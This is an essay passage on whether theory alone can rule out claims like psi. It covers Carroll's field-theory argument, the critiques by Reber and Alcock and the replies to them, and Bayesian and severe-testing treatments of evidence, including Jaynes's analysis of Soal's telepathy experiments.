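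V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particle, and the c's are plain numbers that physicists expect to be around 1. The series never ends, but each later term is divided by a higher power of Λ. In a process with energy E, the φ⁶ term is smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of about (E/Λ)², so the later terms hardly matter far below the cutoff. Close to the cutoff they all matter, and the theory becomes useless. Physicists can therefore use the theory itself to work out roughly the energy at which it stops being reliable.

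Carroll applies this to what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the standard theory of particles with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. He sets the cutoff, Λ, at 10¹¹ electron volts because experiments at the Large Hadron Collider and elsewhere have thoroughly explored collisions between single particles up to about that energy. Chemical reactions involve a few electron volts per particle, and even the nuclear reactions in the sun involve less than 10⁸. For a process with energy E of 10 electron volts, (E/Λ)² is 10⁻²⁰, so unknown physics above the cutoff should change the result by around one part in a hundred billion billion.

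The expectation that the c's are near 1 is a weak point in the argument, and Carroll says philosophers could usefully examine it. Similar expectations have failed badly in other cases, such as the energy of empty space, which is far smaller than physicists would have guessed. But c₆ would have to be about 10²⁰ for the φ⁶ term to matter in chemistry, and physicists would have noticed the enormous effects of such a large term in particle colliders.

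### Why a hidden particle should have turned up already

Even if the known fields behave as expected, unknown ones might also have effects, perhaps through an undiscovered particle that carries thoughts. Carroll's answer to this objection depends on crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory.

If an unknown particle X can affect ordinary matter, it must be able to bounce off a particle of that matter, such as an electron, by exchanging some other particle Y. Physicists draw this as a diagram in which an electron and an X come in, swap a Y and leave. Crossing symmetry means that turning the diagram on its side gives another process that must also be possible, and physicists can calculate its strength from that of the first. In the turned diagram, an electron meets its antiparticle, the two annihilate into a Y, and the Y becomes an X and an anti-X. So a collision between an electron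 and its antiparticle can produce any particle that can affect electrons, if the collision has enough energy.

Experimenters have run such collisions many times. An X might escape from the detector unseen, but it would leave indirect traces. For example, a particle called the Z boson decays faster if there are more kinds of light particles for it to decay into. Physicists used measurements at the Large Electron-Positron Collider to work out how many kinds of neutrino would account for the Z's rate of decay. They got 2.9840, with an uncertainty of 0.0082, which is close to the three kinds they already knew of. Carroll concludes that there is no unknown particle below about 4 × 10¹⁰ electron volts that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. The measurement covers only particles the Z can decay into, so he has to rely on other searches for the rest.

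Vast numbers of neutrinos pass through a person's body in a lifetime, but only about one interacts with an atom there. A particle that carried thoughts would have to interact with the body far more often.

Very heavy particles could be beyond the reach of colliders, but they can't be common, or astronomers would have detected their gravity. Carroll's limit for particles of 10¹¹ electron volts works out at about three per liter of space. A liter of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, so three extra particles in it are unlikely to have much effect.

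That leaves a field whose particles are individually undetectable but together produce a noticeable force, as in gravity. Physicists have looked for new forces by measuring the pull between objects made of different materials. At distances of more than about a tenth of a millimeter, any new force must be weaker than gravity. For distances of around a meter, Carroll in 2008 put the limit at a billionth of gravity's strength.

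Gravity is too weak to bend a spoon. The gravitational force between a five-kilogram head and a fifty-gram spoon one meter away is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. Bending the spoon by hand takes perhaps 20 newtons, a trillion times more. The strongest new force the experiments allow would be a billion times weaker than gravity. Electromagnetism is strong enough, but a field that could bend a spoon would be easy to detect and would dramatically affect nearby electronics.

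### What Carroll assumes and what would escape

Carroll claims that whatever people and spoons do, their atoms obey the Core Theory. He limits this conclusion to the conditions of ordinary human life and doesn't apply it to black holes or the early universe. He expects physicists to discover new particles, and he thinks dark matter alone shows that they haven't found everything. He also doesn't claim that knowing the particles explains psychology or economics.

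The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that, at low energies, any theory that contains particles will look like a quantum field theory, provided that quantum mechanics and relativity hold, at least very nearly, and that distant events do not directly affect each other. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

Carroll lists three ways his argument could fail. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain produces it and a cantaloupe made of the same particles doesn't. He admits he knows of no careful investigation of this, and says there isn't much motivation for one. Something might also steer the results of quantum measurements, so that they only look random, although they are random according to the standard theory. Or the world may not be entirely physical, in which case, Carroll writes, "all bets are off".

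These loopholes matter because a defender of psi would want to use them. Carroll's evidence comes mostly from colliders and from balances with metal weights, not from thinking brains. But he finds it hard to believe that electrons follow different rules in a brain than in a block of granite. Hospital MRI scans also test a small part of this every day, because they work only if hydrogen nuclei in a living brain respond to magnetic fields as physics predicts.

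In 2008 Carroll put the probability that any psi phenomenon is real at substantially less than one in a billion. He joked that, since the world spends a few billion dollars a year on particle physics, he would support spending a few dollars a year on psi research, or even twenty. His probability was tiny but not zero, so evidence could still raise it. Maria, who also started at a billion to one against, needed seven good experiments to change her mind.

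### "Pigs cannot fly"

Reber and Alcock, the psychologists who declared the psi data irrelevant, went further than Carroll. In a 2019 response to Cardeña's review of more than a thousand psi experiments, they argued that every claim of psi conflicts with four principles of science: causality, time's arrow, thermodynamics and the inverse square law. They wrote that pigs cannot fly, so any data that show a flying pig must come from bad methods, bad analysis or fraud.

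The editor of *Skeptical Inquirer*, which ran one version of the article, called it courageous but reported that most of the readers who wrote in objected to the words "cannot" and "impossible", even though they doubted psi themselves.

Cardeña replied that Reber and Alcock had put him in an impossible position by saying that research had produced no evidence for psi while refusing to look at the evidence. He cited five surveys in which between 3% and 14% of scientists called psi impossible, and listed eminent physicists who had been open to it, including Marie Curie and Einstein. He also recalled that chemists once thought one element could not turn into another, until the study of radioactivity showed that this happens all the time.

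None of this shows that psi is possible. A scientist who declines to tick "impossible" on a survey may still think the odds are a billion to one against, as Carroll does. The radioactivity example is better, but it supports Hume's point about frost. Chemists had tried to change elements with fire and acid, which involve a few electron volts per atom, and their rule that elements can't be changed still holds for those methods. Radioactive decay releases around a million times more energy per atom.

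In his reply, *Blind Watchers of Psi* (2019), Bernard Carr, a cosmologist who has followed psi research for over fifty years, agrees with Reber and Alcock that neither relativity nor quantum theory can explain psi. He also accepts Carroll's conclusion that no known force could let people bend spoons with their minds. But he thinks psi isn't an ordinary force, and that a future theory, which physicists need anyway to combine relativity with quantum mechanics, might allow for it. He proposes that physical space and the space of people's perceptions are both parts of a structure with five or more dimensions.

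Carr is right to distinguish what physicists can't explain from what physics rules out. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, for example, but didn't explain it until 1957. But a future theory would have to match the present theory's predictions wherever experiments have confirmed them. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but it predicts almost the same speed for a falling apple.

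George Williams argued that Reber and Alcock were applying simple principles to quantum mechanics and consciousness, two subjects that nobody understands well. He tells of physicists at MIT who laughed at a report of quantum effects in photosynthesis because they thought a leaf was too warm and wet for such effects. A colleague they sent to investigate told them the report was accurate. But in 2020 a large group of specialists reviewed the evidence and concluded that the effects last too briefly to help the plant. The physicists may have been right to doubt the report, but it took years of measurements to test their objection.

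Williams also objects to Reber and Alcock's use of Hume. Hume was writing about witnesses to religious miracles, who were usually few and far away, and Williams sees no reason to apply the argument to laboratory experiments. It applies better than he allows, because an experimenter's report is also testimony, and the reader has to ask how often such reports are wrong, which Reber and Alcock chose not to find out.

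### Testing the four principles

Reber and Alcock's principles need separate treatment, since one of them could exclude psi even if the others don't.

They also object on grounds of causality that psi has no mechanism and that nobody has even suggested one. Bryan Williams (2019), in *Reassessing the "Impossible"*, answers that parapsychologists have published many theories. Even if they hadn't, the lack of a mechanism wouldn't rule psi out, since Newton had none for gravity.

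The arrow of time poses a more serious problem, since precognition seems to need an effect that comes before its cause. George Williams and Carr both point out that physicists have proposed versions of quantum mechanics in which influences travel backward in time. The basic equations of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, and Carroll himself has told an interviewer that, at a very deep level, causes don't have to precede effects. So no one can prove precognition impossible by treating "causes come first" as a law.

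In standard quantum theory, nothing anyone does later changes the probabilities of results already recorded. Versions of the theory with backward influences generally make the same predictions, so they don't let anyone receive messages from the future either. These predictions conflict with claims of precognition based on experiments like those of the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which people guess which of two curtains hides a picture before a computer randomly chooses the answer.

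George Williams mentions the physicist David Bohm's suggestion that people might sense the present probabilities of future events. That wouldn't help Bem's volunteers, because each outcome has a present probability of 50%. Williams also mentions Henry Stapp's suggestion that minds might slightly bias the outcomes of quantum events. This second idea might help them, but it changes quantum theory and is one of the loopholes on Carroll's list.

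On thermodynamics, Reber and Alcock argue that if the future affected the present, energy would have to appear from nowhere. Bryan Williams replies that this assumes precognition works by sending energy through time, and that the experiments give little sign of it. Even if some energy were needed, it could come from the person's last meal. A person would also have enough energy to move small objects by thought. Lifting a fifty-gram spoon by ten centimeters takes about 0.05 joules, which a human brain uses every few thousandths of a second. The difficulty is identifying a force that could transfer that energy from the brain to the spoon.

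A psychic who used no energy would be harder to reconcile with thermodynamics. If people could push the random motion of molecules in one direction without using energy, an engineer could attach a small wheel and have a perpetual motion machine. So thermodynamics rules out some versions of psychokinesis, but only once someone has specified how much energy the psychic uses.

The inverse square law is the weakest of the four. Reber and Alcock note that telepathy reportedly works as well across a continent as across a room, whereas the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. But the law holds only when something spreads out evenly in all directions, because the same amount has to cover a sphere whose area is 4πr². A laser beam crosses a room with almost no loss, and Braude (2019), in *Science Doesn't Dictate What's "Impossible"*, gives the example of shortwave radio, whose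 strength can vary oddly with distance when the atmosphere channels it. A weaker signal can also carry the same message, so a phone call from Australia can be as clear as one from next door.

Defenders of telepathy often turn from this to quantum entanglement, in which measurements on two particles give matching results however far apart the particles are. Reber and Alcock object that nothing passes between the particles, and their argument is the stronger one. In a typical telepathy experiment, somebody picks a picture at random, a sender looks at it, and a receiver elsewhere tries to identify it. If the receiver succeeds, the answer given in one room depends on the picture chosen in another, which amounts to sending a message. Entanglement can't carry messages, because each particle's results look completely random until someone compares them with the other's. Bryan Williams replies that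 psi may not involve sending anything either, but if the receiver regularly picks the right picture, information about it has reached the receiver.

### Why Carroll's argument is stronger

Reber and Alcock are partly right about the physics. Psi does conflict with quantum theory, and they twice came close to identifying how. But each of their four arguments depends on an assumption about how psi would work, for example that it spreads like light from a bulb or requires energy that nobody can supply. As Bryan Williams says, people who haven't examined the experiments are in a poor position to make such assumptions.

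Carroll needs to assume much less. His argument applies however psi works, as long as it eventually moves some ordinary matter. Even telepathy has to do this. If telepathy causes a woman to say she is picturing a lighthouse when she would otherwise have said something else, it has changed how atoms move in her brain, tongue and lungs.

This also answers much of what the philosopher Braude says. He argues that physics describes mechanical forces and leaves out intentions, so it may be no more relevant to psi than to ordinary memory. He thinks that even proof of life after death would leave physics largely unchanged. Carroll thinks that if the Core Theory is right, there is no life after death, because a person's memories are in the arrangement of their atoms and nothing could carry those memories away. Braude may be right that no one will ever describe shyness in terms of quarks, but a shy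 person's atoms still obey the laws for atoms. If a wish could move a spoon without any force acting on it, the spoon's atoms would violate those laws.

George Williams objects, more fairly, that Carroll wrote about bending spoons, while the laboratory experiments on psychokinesis involve tiny shifts in the output of random number generators. Tiny effects need less force, but still far more than is available. If the strongest new force that physics experiments allow over a meter pushed an atom a thousandth of a millimeter, it would give the atom less than a billionth of a billionth of the energy it already has from heat. To defend laboratory psychokinesis, Williams would have to use one of Carroll's three loopholes.

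Carr admits that sensitive instruments are a problem for his side as well. LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, measures movements about a thousandth the size of a proton. If people can move objects by thinking, the hopes of hundreds of physicists ought to show up in its data. Carr says this problem rules out explaining psi by any familiar kind of field or particle. He concludes that psi must work through something outside ordinary space and time, though one might instead conclude that it doesn't happen.

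Carroll's argument justifies assigning psi a very low prior probability, but not calling the data irrelevant. He offers good reasons rather than proof, and he names the assumptions that might be false. An experiment that produced strong, repeatable psi would be evidence that one of them is false, and few results would be more important. His blog post is less careful on this point than his paper. In it he writes that parapsychologists who looked at the laws of physics would finish within thirty seconds.

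### What a sound exclusion needs

To reject a claim on theory alone, scientists need to have tested the theory under the conditions the claim is about. The Core Theory meets this requirement for spoons, but Newton's mechanics would not have met it for fast electrons, because it had been tested only at much lower speeds. It helps a great deal if the theory also indicates where it will stop working, because scientists then don't have to guess how far the existing tests apply. Very few theories outside physics do this, and the physiology behind the heart drugs in CAST did not.

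The claim also has to be definite enough to conflict with established theory. "This machine puts out more energy than it takes in" is definite enough, but no theory excludes a claim as vague as "The mind has powers that science doesn't understand." Carr concedes that critics can say models like his would explain anything, given enough dimensions. Carroll's argument can't exclude a model that could explain anything, but experimenters can't use such a model to predict their results.

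Finally, someone has to derive the conflict with theory from the claim itself, not just from one explanation of it. Carr mentions Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Wegener suggested that forces from the earth's rotation and the tides might push them. In the 1920s Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak, and he was right. But he had ruled out only Wegener's explanation. Nobody had shown that nothing else could move a continent, yet many geologists went on rejecting the movement for another forty years.

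A derivation requires people to state their assumptions, so others can check them. It can't rule out a theory no one has thought of, but it shows what such a theory would have to change. If a psychic says she bends spoons by sending out a force, Carroll's limits rule out her claim. If she answers that there is no force, the limits no longer apply, but she has to explain why the spoon bent.

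## The case for weighing theory and tests together

In the late 1700s, most educated people in France did not believe that stones fall from the sky. Few had seen it happen, and people who knew some mechanics found the idea absurd. In 1803, a shower of stones fell near the town of L'Aigle in Normandy. After the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists studied the fragments, educated people, including the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, changed their minds.

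Bayesians, who use Bayes' rule to judge claims, don't have to say that the doubters reasoned badly before 1803. Theory gave falling stones a low prior probability. A few stories from farmers had too small a Bayes factor to overcome it, but the evidence from L'Aigle was strong enough. On this view, enough good evidence can overcome any theoretical objection that leaves a claim some chance of being true, and a claim can pass a test and still be improbable.

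Most people already reason this way in everyday life. Novella, writing on the website of The NESS, imagines that your spouse comes home with a dented fender, some blood and a few brown hairs, and says the car hit a deer. You would probably believe it, and so would the insurance company. If your spouse offered the same evidence but said the car had hit a bigfoot, you would want more.

Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns its multiplication into addition:

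log (posterior odds) = log (prior odds) + log (Bayes factor)

The prior for a theory already includes the tests that established it, and a new test adds to or subtracts from that total. As Novella puts it, the evidence needed to overturn a conclusion is proportional to the evidence that established it. This is right as long as the old tests bear on the new claim, whereas tests on cannonballs, for example, didn't bear much on Bertozzi's electrons.

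### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is the most popular summary of the Bayesian position. People usually credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, but the idea is much older. Laplace wrote in 1814 that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs, because witnesses can lie or make mistakes, and the less probable the event, the more probable it is that they have. He also wrote that some things are so extraordinary "that nothing can balance their improbability", which comes close to saying that theory alone can be enough to reject a claim.

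Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), by Daniel Loxton, traces the idea through the next century and a half. Many of the people who used it were Christians attacking other believers. In 1824 one of them asked the Quakers' female prophets to perform miracles, because extraordinary claims "can rest only on extraordinary proofs". In 1856 the clergyman William Gordon made the same demand of Spiritualists, who claimed to talk with the dead. Gordon later used the principle to defend his own religion, arguing that the miracles in the Bible were the extraordinary proof.

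In 1911 Joseph Rinn, a friend of the magician Harry Houdini, told the *Washington Post* that "wonderful phenomena demand wonderful evidence" and that mediums had never provided any. The same year, a book defending spirit photography declared that "extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence", which its author believed he was providing.

The Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy wrote in 1899 that the weight of evidence for a claim should be proportional to the claim's strangeness. Big Think traces this wording to Flournoy, who was adapting Laplace, though people often attribute it to Laplace himself. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi came close to the modern slogan in a 1975 letter, using "proof" instead of "evidence". He compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air. Sagan's version was in print by December 16, 1977, when the *Washington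 Post* published it, according to *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. His television series *Cosmos* probably made it famous.

Truzzi and Sagan belonged to the same committee of skeptics, but they interpreted the slogan differently. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, an essay on the dispute, says their disagreement helped cause a major split early in the movement's history. Truzzi came to think that many skeptics who declared things false were making claims of their own and not bothering to prove them.

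Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". He thinks this vagueness has let people use the slogan to discredit research on anomalies, and even to raise doubts about well-supported mainstream hypotheses. Bayes' rule supplies a definition in which a claim is extraordinary if the prior odds against it are high, and the evidence is extraordinary enough if its Bayes factor exceeds those odds. Gordon and the Spiritualists could both have accepted this definition and still disagreed, because they would have used different numbers.

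### Price's reply to Hume

Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, answered Hume's argument about miracles in 1767. He pointed out that people correctly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet readers believe the result a newspaper prints, even if they know the newspaper is wrong in far more than one in a thousand reports. Price imagined a newspaper that was right only two times in three and argued that its report would still overcome odds of thousands to one.

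Hume took this well. He wrote to Price that the argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

Laplace later worked out why Price was right about lotteries. Suppose a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that ticket 79 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. In a second case, she reports that a ball drawn from an urn with 999 black balls and one white one was white. Both events have a prior probability of one in a thousand.

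| | Ticket 79 won | The ball was white |
|---|---|---|
| Odds against it beforehand | 999 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| Chance of this report if it happened | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of this report if it didn't | 0.1/999, or about 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Bayes factor | 8,991 | 9 |
| Probability after the report | 90% | 0.9% |

When the witness misreports the lottery draw, she can name any of 999 wrong numbers, so she will rarely say 79. When she misreports a black ball, she can only say it was white. She is equally honest in both cases, but she will falsely report a white ball about a thousand times as often as she falsely reports ticket 79.

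The lottery report also becomes much less credible if the witness has a reason to say 79. Suppose she has money on that ticket, so that when she lies she picks it one time in nine. Laplace calculated that the probability that her report is true then falls from 90% to 7.5%. Price also saw this problem, and said we would hardly believe a man who told us he had walked past a lottery just as it produced his own age, the day of the month and the year, but would easily believe him if he reported the same three numbers without noticing what they were.

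Reports of miracles, telepathy and miracle cures usually resemble the white ball case. An experiment on telepathy either seems to work or doesn't, so a mistake has a good chance of producing the interesting answer, and people enjoy reporting it. Millican (2024) concludes in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"* that Hume should have compared the improbability of the event with the probability of a false report of that event, rather than with how often such witnesses are wrong in general. This is less convenient for skeptics, who must find out how often people falsely report that sort of event.

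### How possible error limits the evidence

Millican gives the example of a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test for it that is wrong one time in a thousand. If a billion people took the test, about 1,000 of them would have the condition and 999 of those would test positive, but so would 999,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition.

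Experiments have the same problem. Suppose a claim is false, but there is a probability ε that an error or a fraud would produce the data anyway. The data can't be more than certain if the claim is true, so

Bayes factor = P(data if true) / P(data if false) ≤ 1/ε

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the Bayes factor can't be more than 1,000, whatever the data. The probability of a claim that starts at 1 in a million can therefore rise to at most about 1 in 1,000.

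People who have calculated that their results had one chance in a trillion of arising by luck are often surprised that their evidence is much weaker than that figure suggests. The calculation rules out luck but not a loose cable, a dishonest assistant or a mistake in the spreadsheet, and the chance of such errors then determines how strong the evidence is. Running the same experiment for another year in the same laboratory won't help much, but repeating it in a second laboratory could help a great deal. If each laboratory had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, and they didn't share the same faults, the two results together could have a Bayes factor of a million. That would bring a claim with prior odds of one in a million to about even odds.

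### Mrs. Stewart's 37,100 guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a real case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematician in London, tested a woman named Gloria Stewart for telepathy by having her guess which of five cards someone else was looking at. She made 37,100 guesses. By chance she should have got 7,420 right, give or take 77. She got 9,410 right, or 25.4% instead of the expected 20%.

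That may not sound like much, but it is nearly 26 standard deviations above chance. Jaynes compared two hypotheses, that Mrs. Stewart was guessing at random and that she was telepathic enough to be right 25.36% of the time. If f is her actual success rate and p is 0.2, the Bayes factor in favor of telepathy after n guesses is

exp { n [ f ln (f/p) + (1 − f) ln ((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ] }

which comes to about 10¹³⁶. Jaynes had put his own prior odds for extrasensory perception at one to ten billion, or 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10¹²⁶ to 1 in favor, so it looks as if he should have been completely convinced.

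He wasn't, and he explained that the calculation had left something out. Mrs. Stewart might have used a little mirror that nobody noticed. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records, or not reported the days when she did badly, or invented the whole thing. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the innocent ones. Any of them could have produced 9,410 hits about as easily as telepathy could. With luck ruled out,

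probability of telepathy ≈ T / (T + D)

where T is the prior probability of telepathy and D is the total prior probability of all the kinds of deception that would give such scores. (Leaving out possibilities can ruin a Bayesian calculation even when they seem very implausible or nobody has thought of them, as the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Neil Thomason have argued.)

The number of guesses doesn't appear in this formula. If D is 1 in 1,000 and T is Jaynes's one in ten billion, the probability of telepathy rises to one in ten million and stays there. At the rate Mrs. Stewart was scoring, luck would have become no more probable than deception after roughly 800 guesses. Most of the other 36,000 guesses added almost nothing to the probability of telepathy.

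Meanwhile the probability of deception has risen from 0.1% to nearly 100%. Higher scores rule out luck more firmly, so they made Jaynes more confident that something had gone wrong. He said that this kind of experiment could never convince him, but he was open to changing his mind if experimenters could make deception less probable than telepathy.

Later evidence supported his suspicion of Soal. A helper in Soal's earlier experiments on a man named Basil Shackleton said she had seen Soal altering figures on a record sheet. Soal said he had lost the original records on a train. In 1978 Betty Markwick, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, studied the lists of supposedly random digits that had decided which card came next. She found that Soal had used some stretches of digits twice, with extra digits inserted the second time, and that most of these extra digits matched Shackleton's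 correct guesses. When she removed them, Shackleton's score fell to about chance level.

Markwick's discovery was about Shackleton's scores, so it doesn't prove that anyone faked Mrs. Stewart's. But the same man ran both experiments, and nobody could now put the chance of deception as low as 1 in 1,000.

Jaynes had been on the other side of this argument himself. He and his student Larry Bretthorst developed a new way of analyzing signals from magnetic resonance experiments that was better than the usual method by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought other researchers would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement. Since they claimed so much more, people found it easier to believe that they were charlatans. They gave away their computer programs so that doubters could try the method on any data they liked, and it caught on.

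Soal's critics could not do the same with Mrs. Stewart. Jaynes also describes the stones at L'Aigle, where the uneducated people who believed in them turned out to be right. His analysis shows that people who reason correctly can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth, such as an honest parapsychologist.

### How theory and failed tests multiply

When tests fail, theory and evidence both count against the claim, and their effects multiply. If an experiment has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive, each failure has a Bayes factor of about 0.21. Three independent failures have a combined Bayes factor of 0.21 cubed, or about 0.009.

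| Failed replications | Claim that starts at 50% | Claim that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

The claim that started at even odds ends up at 0.9%, almost exactly where the other one began. In this example, a theoretical objection that lowers a claim from 50% to 1% reduces its probability about as much as three failed replications. People who judge every claim by its tests alone can ignore evidence this strong. Theory and testing can also substitute for each other. Someone who doesn't trust the objection can run three more experiments and get about the same answer.

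In practice, people usually try to replicate a result because someone has reported a success. In this experiment, one success has a Bayes factor of 16 and raises the probability of the less plausible claim from 1% to 14%. Three failures afterward lower it to 0.15%. Three successes alone would have raised it from 1% to 98%, so a few good results can overcome a theoretical objection of this size. If the odds against the claim were a billion to one, which is about where Carroll put psi, three successes would raise its probability to only 1 in 240,000.

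All this assumes that the experiments are independent and that the effect, if real, is as large as the one they had 80% power to detect. If three laboratories use the same bad questionnaire, their results together provide little more evidence than one experiment would.

### Where the priors come from

People can use Bayes' rule to update their odds, but their starting odds must come from somewhere else. The physicist Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate who takes telepathy seriously, thinks skeptics get theirs from prejudice. In a 2022 exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he wrote that without real reasons for calling the paranormal impossible, the Bayesian method amounts to saying "I don't believe it, therefore it is not true."

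Not all of Pinker's reasons came from physics. He argued that if people could see the future even slightly better than chance, some of them would have bankrupted casinos and made fortunes on the stock market. Mrs. Stewart beat chance by 27%. A roulette player who beat chance by the same proportion when betting on single numbers would make an average profit of about 23% per bet.

Josephson replied that people with precognition might be rare, like tightrope walkers, and that bookmakers limit the bets of customers who win too much. Pinker answered that those customers win by ordinary means, such as bribing stable hands or seeing a result on television a few seconds early, and that financial markets don't limit winners at all. Pinker's argument is stronger. Anyone can check whether casinos are still in business, so a prior that takes this into account reflects more than his feelings. But it is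 much harder to say whether the casinos' survival makes precognition a thousand or a billion times less probable.

The reader who wrote to Novella about aliens had a more practical worry, that people can look at the evidence first and then choose a prior just low enough to dismiss it. The statistician I. J. Good suggested a way to find out someone's prior before any real data arrive, and Jaynes takes it up in *Queer uses for probability theory*, the chapter that includes Mrs. Stewart. You imagine evidence that would bring you to even odds, and work backward. Suppose you would be undecided about telepathy if somebody correctly named ten digits in a row and you knew there had been no trick or mistake. A person guessing at random would succeed once in ten billion tries, so your prior odds are about one to ten billion, the figure Jaynes gave for himself.

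This can stop people from changing their standard of evidence later, if they do it early enough and write the answer down. It doesn't show whether ten digits was a sensible answer, because someone who starts out prejudiced will give a precise answer that reflects the prejudice.

Novella admits that priors involve judgment, but he says scientists can't avoid judgment, because they also have to decide how well someone ran a study and which flaws matter. He thinks the judgments are easy at the extremes. His example is a company that promoted a small cube it said could recharge phones forever, but wouldn't let anyone open it. People can ask for more evidence about this cube than about a slightly better battery without agreeing on an exact prior. In less obvious cases, he hopes the biases of many scientists will average out.

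Scientists' biases will average out only if they differ. Cardiologists in the 1980s had learned the same physiology, and many had heard it from the same drug companies, so asking more of them about encainide would have given the same answer with more confidence.

When no theory bears on a claim, a prior can come from counting the alternatives. The statistician Andrew Gelman does this in *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths* (2016). Psychologists had reported that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. When others failed to reproduce this, a defender answered that people who liked the elderly slowed down and people who didn't sped up. Gelman pointed out that the effect might equally depend on people's sex, their politics, whether their grandparents were alive, or any of more than a thousand other things. Each of these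 is plausible, just as rolling 1, 4, 3 and 6 in that order with a die is plausible. But the chance of that exact sequence in four rolls is 1 in 1,296, and large effects of all those kinds can't exist at once. Each one therefore needs strong evidence, even though none of them conflicts with any law of nature.

### When people start from different priors

Bayesians usually answer that disagreement doesn't matter much in the end. If two people both give a claim some chance of being true, and agree about what the evidence would look like if it were true and if it were false, enough evidence will bring their views together.

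Overcoming a low prior can take a lot of evidence. Carroll put the probability of psi at less than one in a billion. Pinker repeats a calculation by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, who used a prior of 10⁻²⁰ for illustration and showed that data with a Bayes factor of 19 would raise it only to 19 × 10⁻²⁰. One in a billion and 10⁻²⁰ differ by a factor of a hundred billion, and it would take about nine successful experiments of the kind described above to make up that difference. Neither figure comes with an argument for that exact number.

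More data can also move people's beliefs further apart. Maria started at a billion to one against telepathy, while her friend Tom gives it one chance in ten. Both think there is one chance in a thousand that someone would fake or botch the experiment. After reading about Mrs. Stewart, both rule out luck, so Maria becomes almost certain that the experiment was faked or botched, and Tom becomes 99% sure that it was telepathy. Neither has broken any rule of probability, and another 37,100 guesses would not change either conclusion.

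They could make progress by studying the possibility of deception instead. If the experimenters let a magician they had never met control the cards, and Mrs. Stewart kept scoring well, Maria would have to move toward Tom's view. If Markwick's findings about Soal came out, Tom would move toward Maria's. So they can at least use Bayes' rule to work out what they should be arguing about.

Some statisticians publish only the Bayes factor and leave readers to supply their own priors. This is often a good idea, but the Bayes factor can depend on a prior too. Jaynes compared luck with a telepath who had a success rate of exactly 25.36%, a figure he chose after seeing the scores and that no theory of telepathy had predicted. If he had given equal prior weight to every rate from 20% to 100%, the Bayes factor would have been about 140 times smaller. His Bayes factor was 10¹³⁶, so the reduction would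 not have changed the conclusion, but it could turn a Bayes factor of 16 into evidence against the claim.

### Mayo's objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks assigning probabilities to theories is a mistake. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), she builds on the work of Karl Popper, who said that scientists look for bold theories and then try hard to refute them. A bold theory makes many claims about the world, so it can be wrong in many ways and is improbable from the start. If scientists mainly wanted their claims to be probable, they could claim very little.

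Mayo instead uses probability to describe tests. A claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Whether the claim was plausible beforehand is, she writes, "of little interest, in and of itself". Soal could have produced Mrs. Stewart's high scores by cheating, so his experiments did not test telepathy severely. Mayo can therefore discount the scores without saying how probable telepathy was.

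One of Mayo's examples is kuru, a fatal brain disease that was common among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that anything infectious must contain DNA or RNA, but whatever caused diseases like kuru seemed to consist only of protein. Stanley Prusiner, who named these proteins prions, at first thought he had made a mistake, and other scientists criticized him. The same results kept recurring, experimenters transmitted the disease to animals, and in 1997 Prusiner won a Nobel Prize. Mayo describes this as the refutation of an established theory by severe tests.

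A Bayesian can also explain Prusiner's case, using a low prior and a series of large Bayes factors. On this account, Prusiner first suspected a mistake because a mistake was more probable, and he stopped suspecting one when the results survived his checks. The case fits both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Mayo also doubts that Bayesians can refute anything. They can't reject a theory just because it made the data improbable, since any detailed result is improbable. Jaynes would agree. Even if Mrs. Stewart's true success rate had been 25.36%, the chance of exactly 9,410 hits would have been only about 0.5%. That is why he compared hypotheses. But Mayo replies that a comparison only shows which hypothesis did better, and both could be wrong.

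The strongest Bayesian reply is the example of a genetic test for a rare condition. A healthy person has only a one in a thousand chance of testing positive, so by ordinary standards a positive result comes from a severe test. But the condition is so rare that 1,001 of every 1,002 people who test positive are healthy. Ignoring its rarity would frighten many people for no reason.

Mayo responds to examples like this by arguing that nobody draws theories from a population. Doctors can count how many people have a condition, but nobody has a list of a million theories like homeopathy with the true ones marked. She is right, so a prior for homeopathy will never be as solid as one for a disease.

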